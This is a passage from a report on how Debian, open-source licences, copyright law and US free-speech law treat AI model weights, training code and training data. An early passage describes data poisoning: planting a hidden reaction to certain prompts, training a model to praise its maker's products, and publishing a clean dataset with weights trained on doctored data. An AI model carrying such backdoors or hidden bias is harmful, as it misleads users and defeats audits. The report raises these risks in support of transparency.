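In his final message, Allbery set out a wider idea of source. It should be the preferred form for modification, but people should also be able to audit it, and it should show them or their tools how the work was constructed. Weights are enough for some changes but not all, and they reveal almost nothing about what the developers chose to include in the training data or how they labelled it. An earlier discussion in Debian's deep-learning team, *Explain why freedom matters here*, had made a similar point about a model that moderates comments on a website. Such a model determines which comments appear, though it may look like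 mere data, and people can hardly find out how it does so by examining it.

Allbery was especially worried about tampering. Someone who controls a small part of the training data can plant a hidden reaction to certain prompts, and a company could train a model to praise the company's products. People who have the data at least have a chance to find the cause, remove it and, for smaller models, train a clean version, while people who have only the weights must reverse engineer the model.

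This is a strong argument for publishing data, but users normally can't check which data produced the weights, so a developer who wanted to hide something could release a clean dataset along with weights trained on a doctored one. Allbery had written in an earlier message that if Debian doesn't do the retraining, "we don't really know if we have the real sources", and the retraining may cost more than Debian wants to spend and may not give the same weights anyway.

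In that earlier message, Allbery was much more hesitant about Zhou's rule. Allbery thought that treating weights as a binary and training data as their source was the simplest and most consistent position, but perhaps not a practical one, because the data is often enormous and hardly anyone wants to edit it. Allbery had frequently patched gnubg's ordinary code but had never considered retraining its network. Some developers may also have thrown their data away.

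By the final message, Allbery no longer accepted the loss of training data as a reason for not providing it. Allbery now held that source should mean more than equal footing with the original developers. Equal footing was the test that gnubg's weights had passed in 2018. Allbery also wanted the consent of the people whose creative work goes into a model, and gave the example of a classifier that recognises cats. Training it on photographs is probably lawful whatever their licence, but unless the photographers agree to let others redistribute the photographs, the classifier has no source that Debian can ship and so can't be free software.

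### What each side would have accepted

Mahinovs proposed accepting models only if their developers supplied free software for training and inference, documented the training, and gave others a reliable way to get the same snapshot of the data. A draft alternative titled "Training data is not source code" borrowed the concept of "data information" from the Open Source Initiative, according to a message comparing the drafts (2025). A separate proposal, by a developer identified in the message as Sam, used a more general test of whether people could make modifications in practice.

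The table compares four of the positions.

| | Open Source Initiative | Free Software Foundation | Zhou | Mahinovs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is training data source code? | No | No equivalent of source code exists | In effect, yes | No |
| Must the training code be available? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must the training data be available? | Described in full, and shared where lawful | Yes, all of it, with the four freedoms | Yes | Yes, but not necessarily from Debian or under a free licence |
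| DeepSeek V4, with weights and inference code only | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A model trained on private patient records | Can pass | Nonfree, though use may be excusable | Fails | Probably fails |

All four would reject DeepSeek V4 as it stands, because its developer withheld the training code. They disagree about whether data is source code, but they agree that weights and inference code are not enough, the point that matters most to the publisher of an ordinary open-weight model. The patient-records row is more surprising, because Mahinovs, like the Initiative, denied that training data is source but still wanted outsiders to be able to obtain it.

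### Withdrawal, and practice in 2026

Zhou withdrew the proposal before a vote, so there is no count of how many Debian developers supported it. The arguments on the mailing list show what the informed participants thought, but the project as a whole might have decided differently.

The matter has stayed open since. In November 2025, Pappacoda, who had seconded Zhou's proposal, gave a conference talk in Italy, *why you cannot apt install an llm yet* (2025), on why users still couldn't get a language model through Debian's package manager. The talk compared training data to source code, the neural network to a compiler, and the resulting model to a program. One slide quoted Allbery on gnubg as an example of an old practice that language models had brought into question. Glaser (2026) resubmitted the stricter text in February 2026, during a debate about whether contributors may use AI tools.

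That debate ended in a vote in August. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) reports that, out of eight options, the developers chose "Responsible Use of Generative AI", which neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools and holds contributors responsible for whatever they submit. It beat "none of the above" by 281 votes to 126. All eight options were about how people contribute to Debian, and none defined the source of a model. The winning text leaves the existing rules on software freedom in force and takes no position on whether a model's output derives from its training data, so Glaser's idea that output can be no freer than the model did not become policy.

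Debian now lets its developers write code with the help of a closed model, but it has not yet decided whether an open-weight model can be part of the system. One reaction collected in Slashdot's *Debian Decides* suggests addressing this next, by distinguishing models that run on the user's own computer from cloud models and examining the local models' training data and freedom.

### Facts, meanings and purposes

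Some of these disagreements are about facts that evidence could settle. Participants dispute how far people can change a model without its original data, though nobody denied that people often do so. The Free Software Foundation isn't sure whether further training can remove a bias, and Allbery expects that it depends on the model. The filtering experiments are relevant, but they concern missing knowledge, not bias. Nobody in these debates has shown that people can find a planted behaviour by searching terabytes of text, although Allbery is probably right that they would use other models to try.

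The participants mostly agree about the cost of using training data. Soren Stoutner had called the data "one of the preferred forms", and Mahinovs asked him whether it can still be a preferred form of modification if using it takes 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 processors for a month. Both can accept that figure and still disagree, because Mahinovs is asking what a user can afford to do and Stoutner is asking what a user would want to have.

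That is a disagreement about the meaning of "source". If gnubg's developers really had lost their data, the disagreement would decide whether the package could stay in main. If source is whatever puts users on an equal footing with the developers, the weights would be the source and the package would be free. If source must also show how the work came about, there would be no source and the package would have to leave main. The Initiative and the Foundation add another meaning, on which only something like a program has source code. This changes little, because both list what developers must supply without relying on the word "source".

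The sharpest disagreements are over the purpose of a rule. The Initiative wants a label that developers in medicine and other restricted fields can earn. Mahinovs hoped that an achievable standard would encourage companies to document their data and perhaps to train a second, smaller version only on free material. The Foundation instead expects a strict rule to push people to find solutions they would not look for if they had an easier option. A supporter of Zhou's proposal (2025) wrote that Debian can win some battles, recalling its recognised part in getting Qt, a widely used library, relicensed in 2000.

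These are predictions about how developers respond to rules, and so far neither kind of rule has had much visible effect among the best-known models. The Initiative's lenient definition had been in place for a year and a half when RedMonk found no prominent model that met the G7's similar standard. Most of their developers fall short because they don't publish the training code, not because of the disputed training data. All sides require the code, and privacy law hardly ever prevents developers from releasing it.

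## Whether copyright law and licences treat weights as a program

Debian and the Open Source Initiative could choose what "source" means for a model, but a judge has to start from the statute. Copyright statutes rarely mention source code. They protect computer programs, among other works, and most countries require a work to have a human author. A developer who publishes weights therefore has to consider whether the file is a program and whether anyone owns the copyright in it.

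### Legal definitions of a program

Section 101 of the US Copyright Act defines a computer program as a "set of statements or instructions to be used directly or indirectly in a computer" to bring about a certain result. The word "indirectly" covers source code. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), a federal appeals court confirmed that copyright protects object code too.

Inference code easily meets this definition. So does training code, because the result can be of any kind, including a file of weights. Weights are harder to classify. People use them in a computer to bring about a result, but it is unclear whether they are "statements or instructions". On a narrow reading they are not, because a file of only numbers contains no statement in any programming language. On a broad reading, anything executable in the functional sense would qualify, which includes weights but also a payroll system's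 tax table. No American court seems to have chosen between these readings for weights.

The European Union's 2009 Software Directive protects programs as literary works but deliberately leaves "program" undefined. It covers programs in any form, as well as preparatory design material from which a program can result. A written specification of a model's architecture probably qualifies as preparatory design material, since a programmer can write inference code from it. Training data could qualify only if the weights that result from it are a program.

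The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar question in *Sony v Datel* (2024). Datel sold software that let PlayStation players get around limits in a racing game, such as how often they could use a turbo boost. The software changed the values of variables that the running game kept in memory, but not the game's code. The court held that the Directive did not protect those values, because nobody could reproduce the program from them. Inference code also reads weights as the values of variables, so the ruling makes it more likely that a European court would treat weights as data. It doesn't settle the question, because the game generated its values as it ran, whereas a developer distributes weights as a finished file.

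Whether weights count as a program has practical effects in Europe. Anyone entitled to use a program may observe, study and test how it works, and a contract cannot take this right away. The program's owner controls any alteration of it, and fine-tuning would probably count as alteration.

English judges have called weights a program, but in a patent case. British law does not allow patents on computer programs "as such", and the company Emotional Perception AI had applied for a patent on a system that recommends music with a neural network. In July 2024 the Court of Appeal held that the network's weights were a program because they make a machine process information in a particular way. The court considered it irrelevant that training, not a person, had produced them. In February 2026 the UK Supreme Court allowed the company's appeal under a new test for patents, but it still regarded a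 neural network as a program.

This is the functional sense of "executable". It suits patent law, which is concerned with what an invention does, so the Court of Appeal could ignore the fact that no programmer wrote the weights. Copyright protects what an author has expressed, so the lack of a programmer is the main obstacle to copyright in weights.

### Copyright in the weights themselves

Weights could be protected by copyright without being a program, because American law counts works written in numbers as literary works. But the work must be original and have a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed the need for a human author in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a picture that the applicant attributed entirely to a machine. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) concludes that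 weights are unlikely to meet these requirements, although there is no settled precedent. Michael Dolan, who oversees legal programmes at the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, says of weights in TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, "It's basically data at that point."

The best argument for copyright in weights is that the developer is like a photographer. A camera records the image mechanically, but the photographer chooses the subject, angle and light, and courts have long accepted those choices as authorship. An AI developer similarly chooses the data, architecture and settings. Numbers can also be original if they express someone's judgement. In *CDN v. Kapes* (1999), an American court protected a company's estimates of what collectible coins were worth.

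But a photographer can foresee roughly how the picture will look, while no developer decides that a given weight should be 0.5 rather than −3. In *Southco v. Kanebridge* (2004), another American court refused to protect nine-digit part numbers because, once the manufacturer knew a part's features, its numbering rules left no room for creativity. Training is less rigid, since it usually starts from random values, but a developer does not author what chance produces either. The expense of training does not support a claim to copyright, because the US Supreme Court ruled in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that hard work alone does not earn it. A developer's selection of training texts may be original, but then copyright protects the collection, and the weights do not reproduce the selection in a form a reader could recognise.

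These arguments suggest that the weights of an ordinary language model have no copyright in the United States. The arguments do not apply to weights that Tracr compiles from a human-written program. Those weights are a translation of the program, much like object code, so the programmer's copyright should extend to them.

Other rules in Britain and the EU might protect weights where ordinary copyright does not. British law gives copyright in a computer-generated work with no human author to the person who made the necessary arrangements, though the work must still be original. The EU has a separate 15-year right that rewards investment in a database. However, a database must be a collection of independent items, and weights may not qualify because a single weight means nothing without the others. The Court of Justice also decided in 2004, in a case about horse-racing fixtures, that only money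 spent on collecting or checking existing data counts, not money spent on creating it.

Whether weights have copyright matters because open-source licences give permission to copy on certain conditions. Someone who ignores the conditions infringes copyright, as an American appeals court held in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a dispute over software for model trains. If weights have no copyright, nobody needs permission to copy them, and the conditions bind only people who have agreed to them as a contract. Chae and colleagues note that American courts are generally sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. The lack of copyright would be a serious problem for Moonshot, whose licence for Kimi K3 limits what large hosting companies may do. It would hardly affect DeepSeek, whose MIT licence imposes almost no conditions.

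### Copies of other people's works

Two European courts ruled on weight files in November 2025. Both cases were about whether a file of weights contains copies of the works that the developer used for training, which does not determine whether the file is a program. An e-book, for example, contains a copy of a novel but is not a program.

The English case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI. During the trial, the photo agency Getty Images dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom (Tobitt, 2025). It kept its claim that Stability had imported an "infringing copy", which the statute defines as an article whose making in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model could be an infringing copy without being or including a copy of any photograph. It did not argue that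 the model was or included one, according to Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects*.

The High Court accepted that an "article" can be an intangible electronic item (Mondaq, *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*), so weights can in principle be an infringing copy. But Getty's claim failed because the judge held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and on the evidence the weights had never contained or stored Getty's photographs (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

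The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point in December 2025, according to IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. The case tracker in Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists the appeal as pending. Open-weight developers have more to lose from the appeal than their competitors do. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that Stability brought weights into the United Kingdom only with the downloadable version. The weights behind the web version stayed on servers abroad, so a court would presumably not treat that version as infringing even if Getty won.

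The Munich Regional Court ruled on 11 November 2025 in favour of GEMA, a society that collects royalties for German songwriters. GEMA had shown that simple prompts made ChatGPT output the lyrics of nine songs largely word for word. The lyrics were too long and distinctive for this to be coincidence, the court found, so it concluded that OpenAI's models had memorised them. It held that the parameters contained copies of the lyrics, even though training had broken them up into probabilities, because people could still perceive them with technical help. The court also held that Germany's exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for analysis, did not cover memorisation. OpenAI could still appeal, so higher courts may disagree.

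The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Getty did not claim that its photographs were in the weights, while GEMA's court papers included lyrics that the model had output. An English ruling that memorised text can never be a copy would conflict with the GEMA ruling, but the High Court did not need to decide that question.

The US Copyright Office also thinks the answer depends on the model. The early version of its report on generative AI training, from May 2025, concludes that weights may infringe copyright if the model has retained substantial protected expression. In that case, someone who copies the weights may infringe too, even if they had no part in the training. This affects everyone who downloads an open-weight model and uploads it again. The developer's licence is no defence, because the developer can't give permission on behalf of other copyright holders.

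By the Munich court's reasoning, the weights of the tiny transformer that memorised the Linux kernel contain a copy of the kernel, so the kernel's GPL licence would apply to them whatever licence the transformer's author chose. The source code that the GPL requires would then be the kernel's text from 1994, not the transformer's training program. But containing a copy of a program would not make the weights a program, just as it does not make a scanned printout one.

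### A model released under the GPL

Suppose copyright does protect weights, and a company called Alder publishes a language model under version 3 of the GPL. It releases the weights and inference code but keeps the training code and data private. Another company, Birch, fine-tunes the model on 20,000 customer-service conversations and sells copies of the result.

If the weights are object code, Birch must offer its customers the Corresponding Source. It can supply its own fine-tuning script and, if privacy law allows, the conversations. For the original weights it would also need Alder's training code and arguably Alder's training data. Birch has neither, and it can't direct customers to Alder, because Alder doesn't publish them. Under the GPL, a distributor who can't meet all the licence's conditions may not distribute at all. Even someone who passes on Alder's model unchanged would face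 the same problem.

Only Alder could lawfully distribute the supposedly free model, since a copyright owner doesn't need a licence for its own work. Alder might not be able to fix this, because it may have no right to republish its data.

If the weights are source code, they are their own Corresponding Source. Birch has to put its version under the GPL, state that it changed the model and when, and keep the existing notices, but it can keep the conversations private.

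A judge would probably hesitate to read the licence in a way that makes it useless to everyone but Alder. By publishing the weights without the data, Alder also suggested that it considered the weights sufficient. Both points favour Birch, but only if Alder owns everything in the release. If Alder had built its model on someone else's GPL-licensed weights, it would have the same duties as Birch. In the Debian debate, experienced people disagreed about how to apply the phrase "preferred form" to the same file.

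Birch can avoid the problem by keeping its model on its own servers and selling access, because the ordinary GPL requires source only from those who distribute copies. A variant called the Affero GPL also requires source from those who let people use a modified program over a network.

A third outcome follows if weights have no copyright. The GPL applies only to a "copyrightable work", so it would not cover the weights. Birch could sell its version under any terms it liked and would owe source only for the inference code, if it distributed that too. A developer who chooses the GPL to make others share their improvements may therefore be unable to enforce that requirement.

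Training data can raise a similar problem, because some datasets have a Creative Commons ShareAlike licence, which requires people to share adaptations on the same terms. According to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, whether this requirement covers a model trained on the data depends on the facts of each case. The argument that it does is much stronger if the model contains recognisable parts of the dataset, as the Munich court found for song lyrics.

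### MIT and Apache

Most developers avoid these difficulties by choosing a permissive licence. Among the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, Chae and colleagues counted 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT, together 57%. Under either licence, Birch could sell its fine-tuned weights without supplying any source.

The Apache licence distinguishes source form from object form, in words close to the GPL's, but allows people to distribute either one. The distinction affects only small matters, such as where certain notices have to appear.

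| Licence | Duties if weights are source code | Duties if weights are object code | Duties if weights have no copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPLv3 | Use the GPL; mark changes; keep notices | The same, and supply the Corresponding Source, perhaps including training data | None for the weights |
| MIT | Keep the copyright and licence notice | The same | None under copyright law |
| Apache 2.0 | Include the licence; mark changes; keep notices | Nearly the same | None under copyright law |

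Both licences were written for software, and the MIT licence gives permission to deal in "the Software". A developer who attaches it to a weight file could hardly argue that it does not cover the weights. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that the terms of permissive licences are fairly easy to apply to models, but added that there are still "strong arguments" for regarding training data as the AI equivalent of source code. The two views are compatible because a permissive licence can be legally adequate even when a release lacks its source.

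### One licence for every part of a release

The Linux Foundation's OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights) licence avoids classifying the files. The first version appeared in 2025 and version 1.1 in May 2026. Dolan submitted version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative for approval on 13 August. In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) explains that academic researchers had found it complicated to choose separate licences for code, data and documentation, and wanted one that fitted everything.

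The licence covers "Model Materials", meaning one or more models, with their architecture and parameters, and any data, documentation and software that comes with them. Recipients may use all of this without restriction under any copyright, patent, database or trade secret rights that exist in it. They must keep the licence text and notices when they redistribute any of it, but have no obligations for the model's outputs. The licence never uses the terms "source code" or "object code", and it doesn't require developers to publish any particular component. Developers can therefore use it whether they release only the weights or include all the training data.

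OpenMDW also tries to deal with the possibility that weights have no copyright. Its opening sentence uses the language of a contract, saying that anyone who exercises the rights accepts the agreement. That may not be enough, because if no law stops people from copying the weights, they can do so without relying on the licence, and a court may not find that they accepted it. In the review thread, Colagioia (2026) quotes a participant who acknowledged that nobody yet knows which legal regime, if any, protects models, but did not consider this a reason to reject the licence.

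The licence does not protect against claims like Getty's or GEMA's. It makes recipients responsible for clearing any rights others have in the materials.

### Objections to OpenMDW

The main dispute is over a clause that ends all of a recipient's rights if they sue anyone over a claim that the Model Materials infringe a patent or copyright, unless the other side sued first. Apache 2.0 has a similar clause, but only patent lawsuits trigger it, and it ends only patent rights.

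Within an hour of the submission, Fontana (2026) warned in the same thread that a programmer who believes a model infringes the copyright in their code, and sues its developer, would lose the right to use both the model and any Python code that came with it. Fontana didn't know of any approved licence with this effect, and thought it especially sensitive at a time when many open-source programmers believe that AI companies have misused their work.

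A later message in *For Approval* suggests ending only the rights to the parameters, since a copyright claim would realistically be about them. That would match the penalty to the claim more fairly, but the penalty might be weak. If weights have no copyright, a claimant who loses the licence may still be able to use them, and would clearly lose only the accompanying code.

Stefano Maffulli wondered why anyone would want to keep using a model they accuse of containing stolen work. Fleming (2026) replied that claimants would need it to collect evidence. A claimant who loses the licence on filing the lawsuit could no longer run the model, nor could their expert. GEMA's case depended on this kind of evidence, although GEMA could get it from a hosted service.

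Dolan answered that the Initiative had already approved a licence with a comparable clause, from the library organisation OCLC. The clause in OpenMDW follows one in NVIDIA's earlier model licence. In another reply, Dolan argued that critics were applying a new standard to a licence that met the published one, and that they should propose changing the Open Source Definition instead. Chestek (2026), a lawyer taking part in the review, thinks the definition is missing something. She would also ask whether a licence encourages or discourages sharing, because some past licences met the written definition while giving one company an advantage.

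Participants also disagreed about what kind of licence they were judging. In a message quoted by Dolan, Fontana called it a "plain old software license" because developers can use it for ordinary code, and said he might view a licence for weights alone differently. Another participant in *For Approval* replied that the Initiative has no looser standard for AI, because it judges AI licences against the Open Source Definition, like any other licence, and also against its definition of Open Source AI.

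The Open Source Initiative's *August 2026 Archives by thread* (2026) contains 102 messages from its review list, more than 80 of them about OpenMDW. The Initiative had made no decision by early September, when RedMonk thought concerns about the clause and the definitions might still cause the application to fail.

Developers are already using OpenMDW without waiting for approval. By the end of August, 12 publishers had released 48 groups of models under the licence, according to the project's own count in *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026). NVIDIA is the most prominent, with 19 models in Dolan's submission. Fontana told TechTarget that he saw no compelling reason to prefer OpenMDW to Apache 2.0. The practical difference is small for a developer who publishes only weights and inference code, since neither licence requires the release of training code or data.

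## Source code, object code and weights in American free-speech law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", limits the government's power to stop a developer from publishing a model. American courts have treated source code, and sometimes object code, as speech, so it matters to developers of open-weight models whether weights resemble either.

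### What protection would change

A court first decides whether the First Amendment covers an activity. If it does, the government must pass one of several demanding tests, but it can still win.

| Situation | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| The rule doesn't restrict speech | A rational connection to a legitimate aim |
| The rule restricts speech because of what it does, not what it expresses (intermediate scrutiny) | An important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas, and no more restriction of speech than necessary |
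| The rule restricts speech because of what it expresses (strict scrutiny) | A compelling aim and a narrowly tailored rule |
| People need permission before they publish (prior restraint) | Reasons strong enough to overcome a presumption that the rule is unconstitutional, plus clear criteria, deadlines and quick review by a court |

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024), a civil-liberties group, applied these tests to proposals for regulating open-weight models. If weights are speech, a requirement to get a licence before releasing them would be the hardest rule to defend, and penalties after publication would be easier. A duty to disclose facts about a model also raises free-speech concerns, but courts are more lenient toward such duties when they apply to businesses.

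### Encryption and DVDs

In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. Export rules required him to ask the State Department for permission to publish it, and the department refused for both the source code and a paper describing the algorithm. Bernstein sued. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) reports that the district court held source code to be as expressive as mathematical or musical notation. The court also protected object code, reasoning that a compiled program still contains the text of its source. This reasoning describes compiling poorly, because compiling discards much of the source text.

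A divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein in 1999, but on narrower grounds. It protected encryption source code because cryptographers used it to state ideas precisely and to review each other's work. It did not decide whether object code was protected, because it had no evidence that people used object code expressively. The dissenting judge considered source code a tool for building an encryption machine.

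The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the case ended before they ruled. Lawyers and judges still cite the panel's reasoning, but it binds no court. This matters because the Ninth Circuit includes California, where many American AI companies have their headquarters.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned the same export rules. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming, as musicians use scores. It did not require evidence about how people used Junger's programs. Because code also makes computers do things, the court chose intermediate scrutiny. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the rules could stand, although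 CDT writes that the government failed this test. *Junger* remains binding in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued a magazine publisher who had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, as both source code and object code. The Second Circuit held that both forms can be speech. It reasoned that a novel written in the ones and zeros of object code would still be a novel, and no harder to read than a Sanskrit novel is for someone who doesn't know Sanskrit. But the court upheld an order against posting the program because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs, not any idea it expressed. *Corley* is still binding in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

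The court also distinguished between the people or machines a programmer might address. Commands to a computer are never protected speech. Communication with a program's user may be, depending on whether it conveys information to the user's mind or only triggers an action. Communication with another programmer is the most clearly protected, and it was the reason the court extended protection to object code.

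### Files for 3D-printed guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns with a 3D printer, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. The State Department ordered the company's founder, Cody Wilson, to take files down (Blackman, 2020, *The Right to Code and Share Arms*), and the company sued. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit declined to suspend the restrictions while the case continued, but it did not decide whether the files were speech. The parties settled in 2018.

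That year New Jersey made it a crime to give unlicensed people in the state digital instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. Defense Distributed and a gun-rights group challenged the law, arguing that all computer code is protected speech. The Third Circuit ruled against them on 12 February 2026. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote for the court that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. Whether it covers a particular piece of code depends on several facts:

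- its technical nature, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it
- who is communicating through it, and with whom
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both
- what it communicates, if anything.

Krause rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music because a score has no purely functional use, and considered pilots' navigation charts a closer comparison. These charts are full of information, but courts have treated them as products, like a compass, rather than as speech.

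The court never decided whether gun files are speech, because the complaint listed many file types without explaining which ones could program a printer or what each one communicated. The company had declined an invitation to add these details. Krause also noted that design files may not fit neatly into source code or object code. Weights fit no better, so a developer who sues over a ban on releasing them can't rely on calling them one or the other. In the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, the developer would have to describe who reads the weights and what they learn from them.

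The company's lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), object to this order of analysis in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. They argue that the *Junger* court was right to accept first that code is speech, and to consider its function only when deciding how much regulation to allow. Otherwise, they say, people who publish in an unfamiliar format must supply an expert explanation of it before a court will examine the government's reasons. They report that a federal court in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's test two weeks after the ruling and denied another plaintiff temporary protection.

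The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that the Court asked New Jersey to respond to the petition. The state filed its opposition on 25 November. As of early December, the Court had not decided whether to hear the case.

### Rozenshtein's case against protecting weights

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that "code is speech" was always an exaggeration of *Bernstein*. He borrows legal scholar Orin Kerr's objection to *Junger* that almost any object conveys information about itself. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to let someone take it apart, but this doesn't make padlocks speech. Rozenshtein therefore thinks the First Amendment should cover code only when people use it much as they use language and its expressive role outweighs its practical one.

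In his view, weights fail this test because people distribute them to make computers perform inference, not to tell each other anything. They are also unsuitable for communication. He contrasts a short Python program that defines a toy model with the model's weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the program, but even an expert learns nothing from reading the weights.

Rozenshtein calls weights "machine-readable instructions", although strictly they are data that instructions operate on. The distinction doesn't affect his argument, which depends on why people exchange weights. Courts treat navigation charts as tools even though charts aren't instructions either.

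His claim that later courts have avoided protecting object code is weaker, because the Second Circuit did protect it in *Corley*. But the court's example was a novel that somebody wrote and then encoded, and nobody wrote the content of a trained model in that way. *Corley* would apply better to weights that Tracr compiles from a human-written program, since another programmer could in principle recover that program from the weights.

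Trevino and Nikolich (2026) agree with him in *Securing the Weights* that weights are mainly functional and that distributing them is conduct rather than speech.

### Weights as expression or scientific data

Rozenshtein was responding to *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), a letter to the Commerce Department led by CDT and Mozilla. Twenty-three organisations signed it, including the Open Source Initiative, as did academics such as Schneier. The letter makes its constitutional claim in a footnote, which says courts "may find" that export controls on weights restrict scientific speech, as they had found for controls on encryption source code.

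In its own comment, filed two days later, CDT is more open about the difficulty. It concedes that weights are not code and that people can't understand them directly, and compares them to a very complex database. But it argues that weights may be even more expressive than encryption code, because they reflect a vast amount of human language and people can "read" them with inference software.

A person who runs a model is reading only in a stretched sense of the word. They get an answer that depends on the prompt and that the developer has probably never seen, whereas a digital book shows the text its author put there. This makes the weights look more like a tool for producing speech than a message from the developer.

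A more modest argument is that weights are scientific data. Few people can interpret a seismograph's raw output, but a law against publishing it would clearly restrict science. The Supreme Court also wrote in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about pharmacy records, that creating and sharing information is speech. But Krause treats that sentence as a passing remark, because the Court decided the case on the assumption that the records were a mere commodity. Rozenshtein objects that even if scientific data is protected, people mainly use weights to run a model, not to study what they describe.

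His reply works well for DeepSeek V4 but less well for the checkpoints of a model like Pythia, which researchers use to study how a model learns. Those checkpoints are much more like a series of measurements. A court that considers how people use a file could reasonably protect them but not a commercial release.

### Paradis's reply

*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) is still the most developed direct reply to Rozenshtein. Advocates writing in 2026 have concentrated on model outputs. Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, distinguishes instructions from data. He argues that inference code is a set of instructions, which courts often let governments restrict, as with instructions for making illegal drugs. He argues that a language model's weights are data representing a huge collection of human speech, so laws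 against distributing them should face strict scrutiny. He assumes that models of proteins or the game of Go get only the protection given to scientific data.

This reverses the usual ranking, in which readable source code has the best claim to First Amendment protection. Paradis defends the reversal mainly with *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court wrote that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive, even when algorithms do the curating. AI developers also select and weight their training texts. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. Chinese regulators inspect both training data and answers to make sure models express approved ideas.

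Paradis also answers the objection that weights are unreadable. Nearly all electronic speech, including the music on a CD, is unreadable until software decodes it, and the Supreme Court has never required speech to convey a clear idea.

Paradis is right that unreadability alone can't settle the matter, but the comparison with curation is less convincing. A social media company that curates posts still shows people the posts, whereas a model doesn't normally present its training texts. Developers also make many of their choices to improve performance, not to express a point of view. His argument is strongest for a model whose developer deliberately gave it an outlook, such as one trained to argue for a religion or a political programme.

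Even if weights aren't speech, the government couldn't freely ban models for their politics. In *Sorrell*, the Supreme Court assumed that pharmacy records weren't speech but still struck down the restriction on them, because the state wanted to suppress a message it disliked. A ban on conservative models would probably fail for the same reason, but a ban based on a model's ability to help with cyberattacks wouldn't have this problem.

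### The rights of people who run models

A restriction on weights might also violate the rights of users. Rozenshtein thinks a video game's object code isn't speech, but he accepts that the government couldn't ban the game's sale on that ground alone. People who want to write or learn with a model could make a similar argument, and CDT points out that the First Amendment protects the right to receive information as well as to express it.

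Rozenshtein answers that most people use models through a company's website and don't need the weights. That is true, but researchers who need to record a model's internal activations do need them, as do writers who want to work without a company's filters. Their best argument is that no hosted service would let them do the same things. The government could respond that a ban on a few dangerous models would leave them thousands of others.

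The law is also unsettled on how much protection a model's output has. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Florida was "not prepared" in 2025 to hold that a language model's output is speech, and that the case settled. Lyons thinks many outputs are protected, and TechFreedom takes the same view in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026). The law professor Peter Salib proposes a middle position, in which courts would review restrictions on outputs as leniently as they review rules about listening or about tools such as loudspeakers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* uses similar reasoning to conclude that a ban on distributing models with hazardous capabilities could survive a First Amendment challenge.

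Users' rights are especially important for Chinese models. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so DeepSeek, operating from China, probably couldn't challenge an American ban on its weights. Its American users might be able to, because the Court decided in 1965 that Americans have a right to receive political publications from abroad.

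### Would readable weights change the answer?

The claim that nobody can read weights is weaker than it was in 2024, because researchers can now describe what most neurons in some models respond to. But they learned this only by running the models and analysing the results. Rozenshtein had made an exception for "sophisticated computational analysis", so these findings weaken his point without refuting it.

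Better tools for interpreting weights would help a developer answer the objection that weights convey nothing to people, but they wouldn't show that the developer was communicating. A geologist can learn a lot from a rock, but selling rocks isn't speech. Both the *Bernstein* panel and the Third Circuit relied on how people use the code, and most people who download weights want to run them.

Readability would matter more if researchers began to use weights to explain things to each other. A researcher might find the neurons responsible for an error, edit them and publish both versions of the model so that colleagues can inspect the difference, much as cryptographers used source code in *Bernstein*. The researcher would have a reasonable claim to free-speech protection, but that claim wouldn't extend to every company that releases a model.

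### Training code, inference code and weights

No American court appears to have ruled on whether the First Amendment covers weights. The table shows how the three main precedents would probably apply to each component.

| Component | *Junger* (2000) | *Corley* (2001) | Third Circuit (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | Covered | Covered | Probably covered if the developer publishes it to explain a method |
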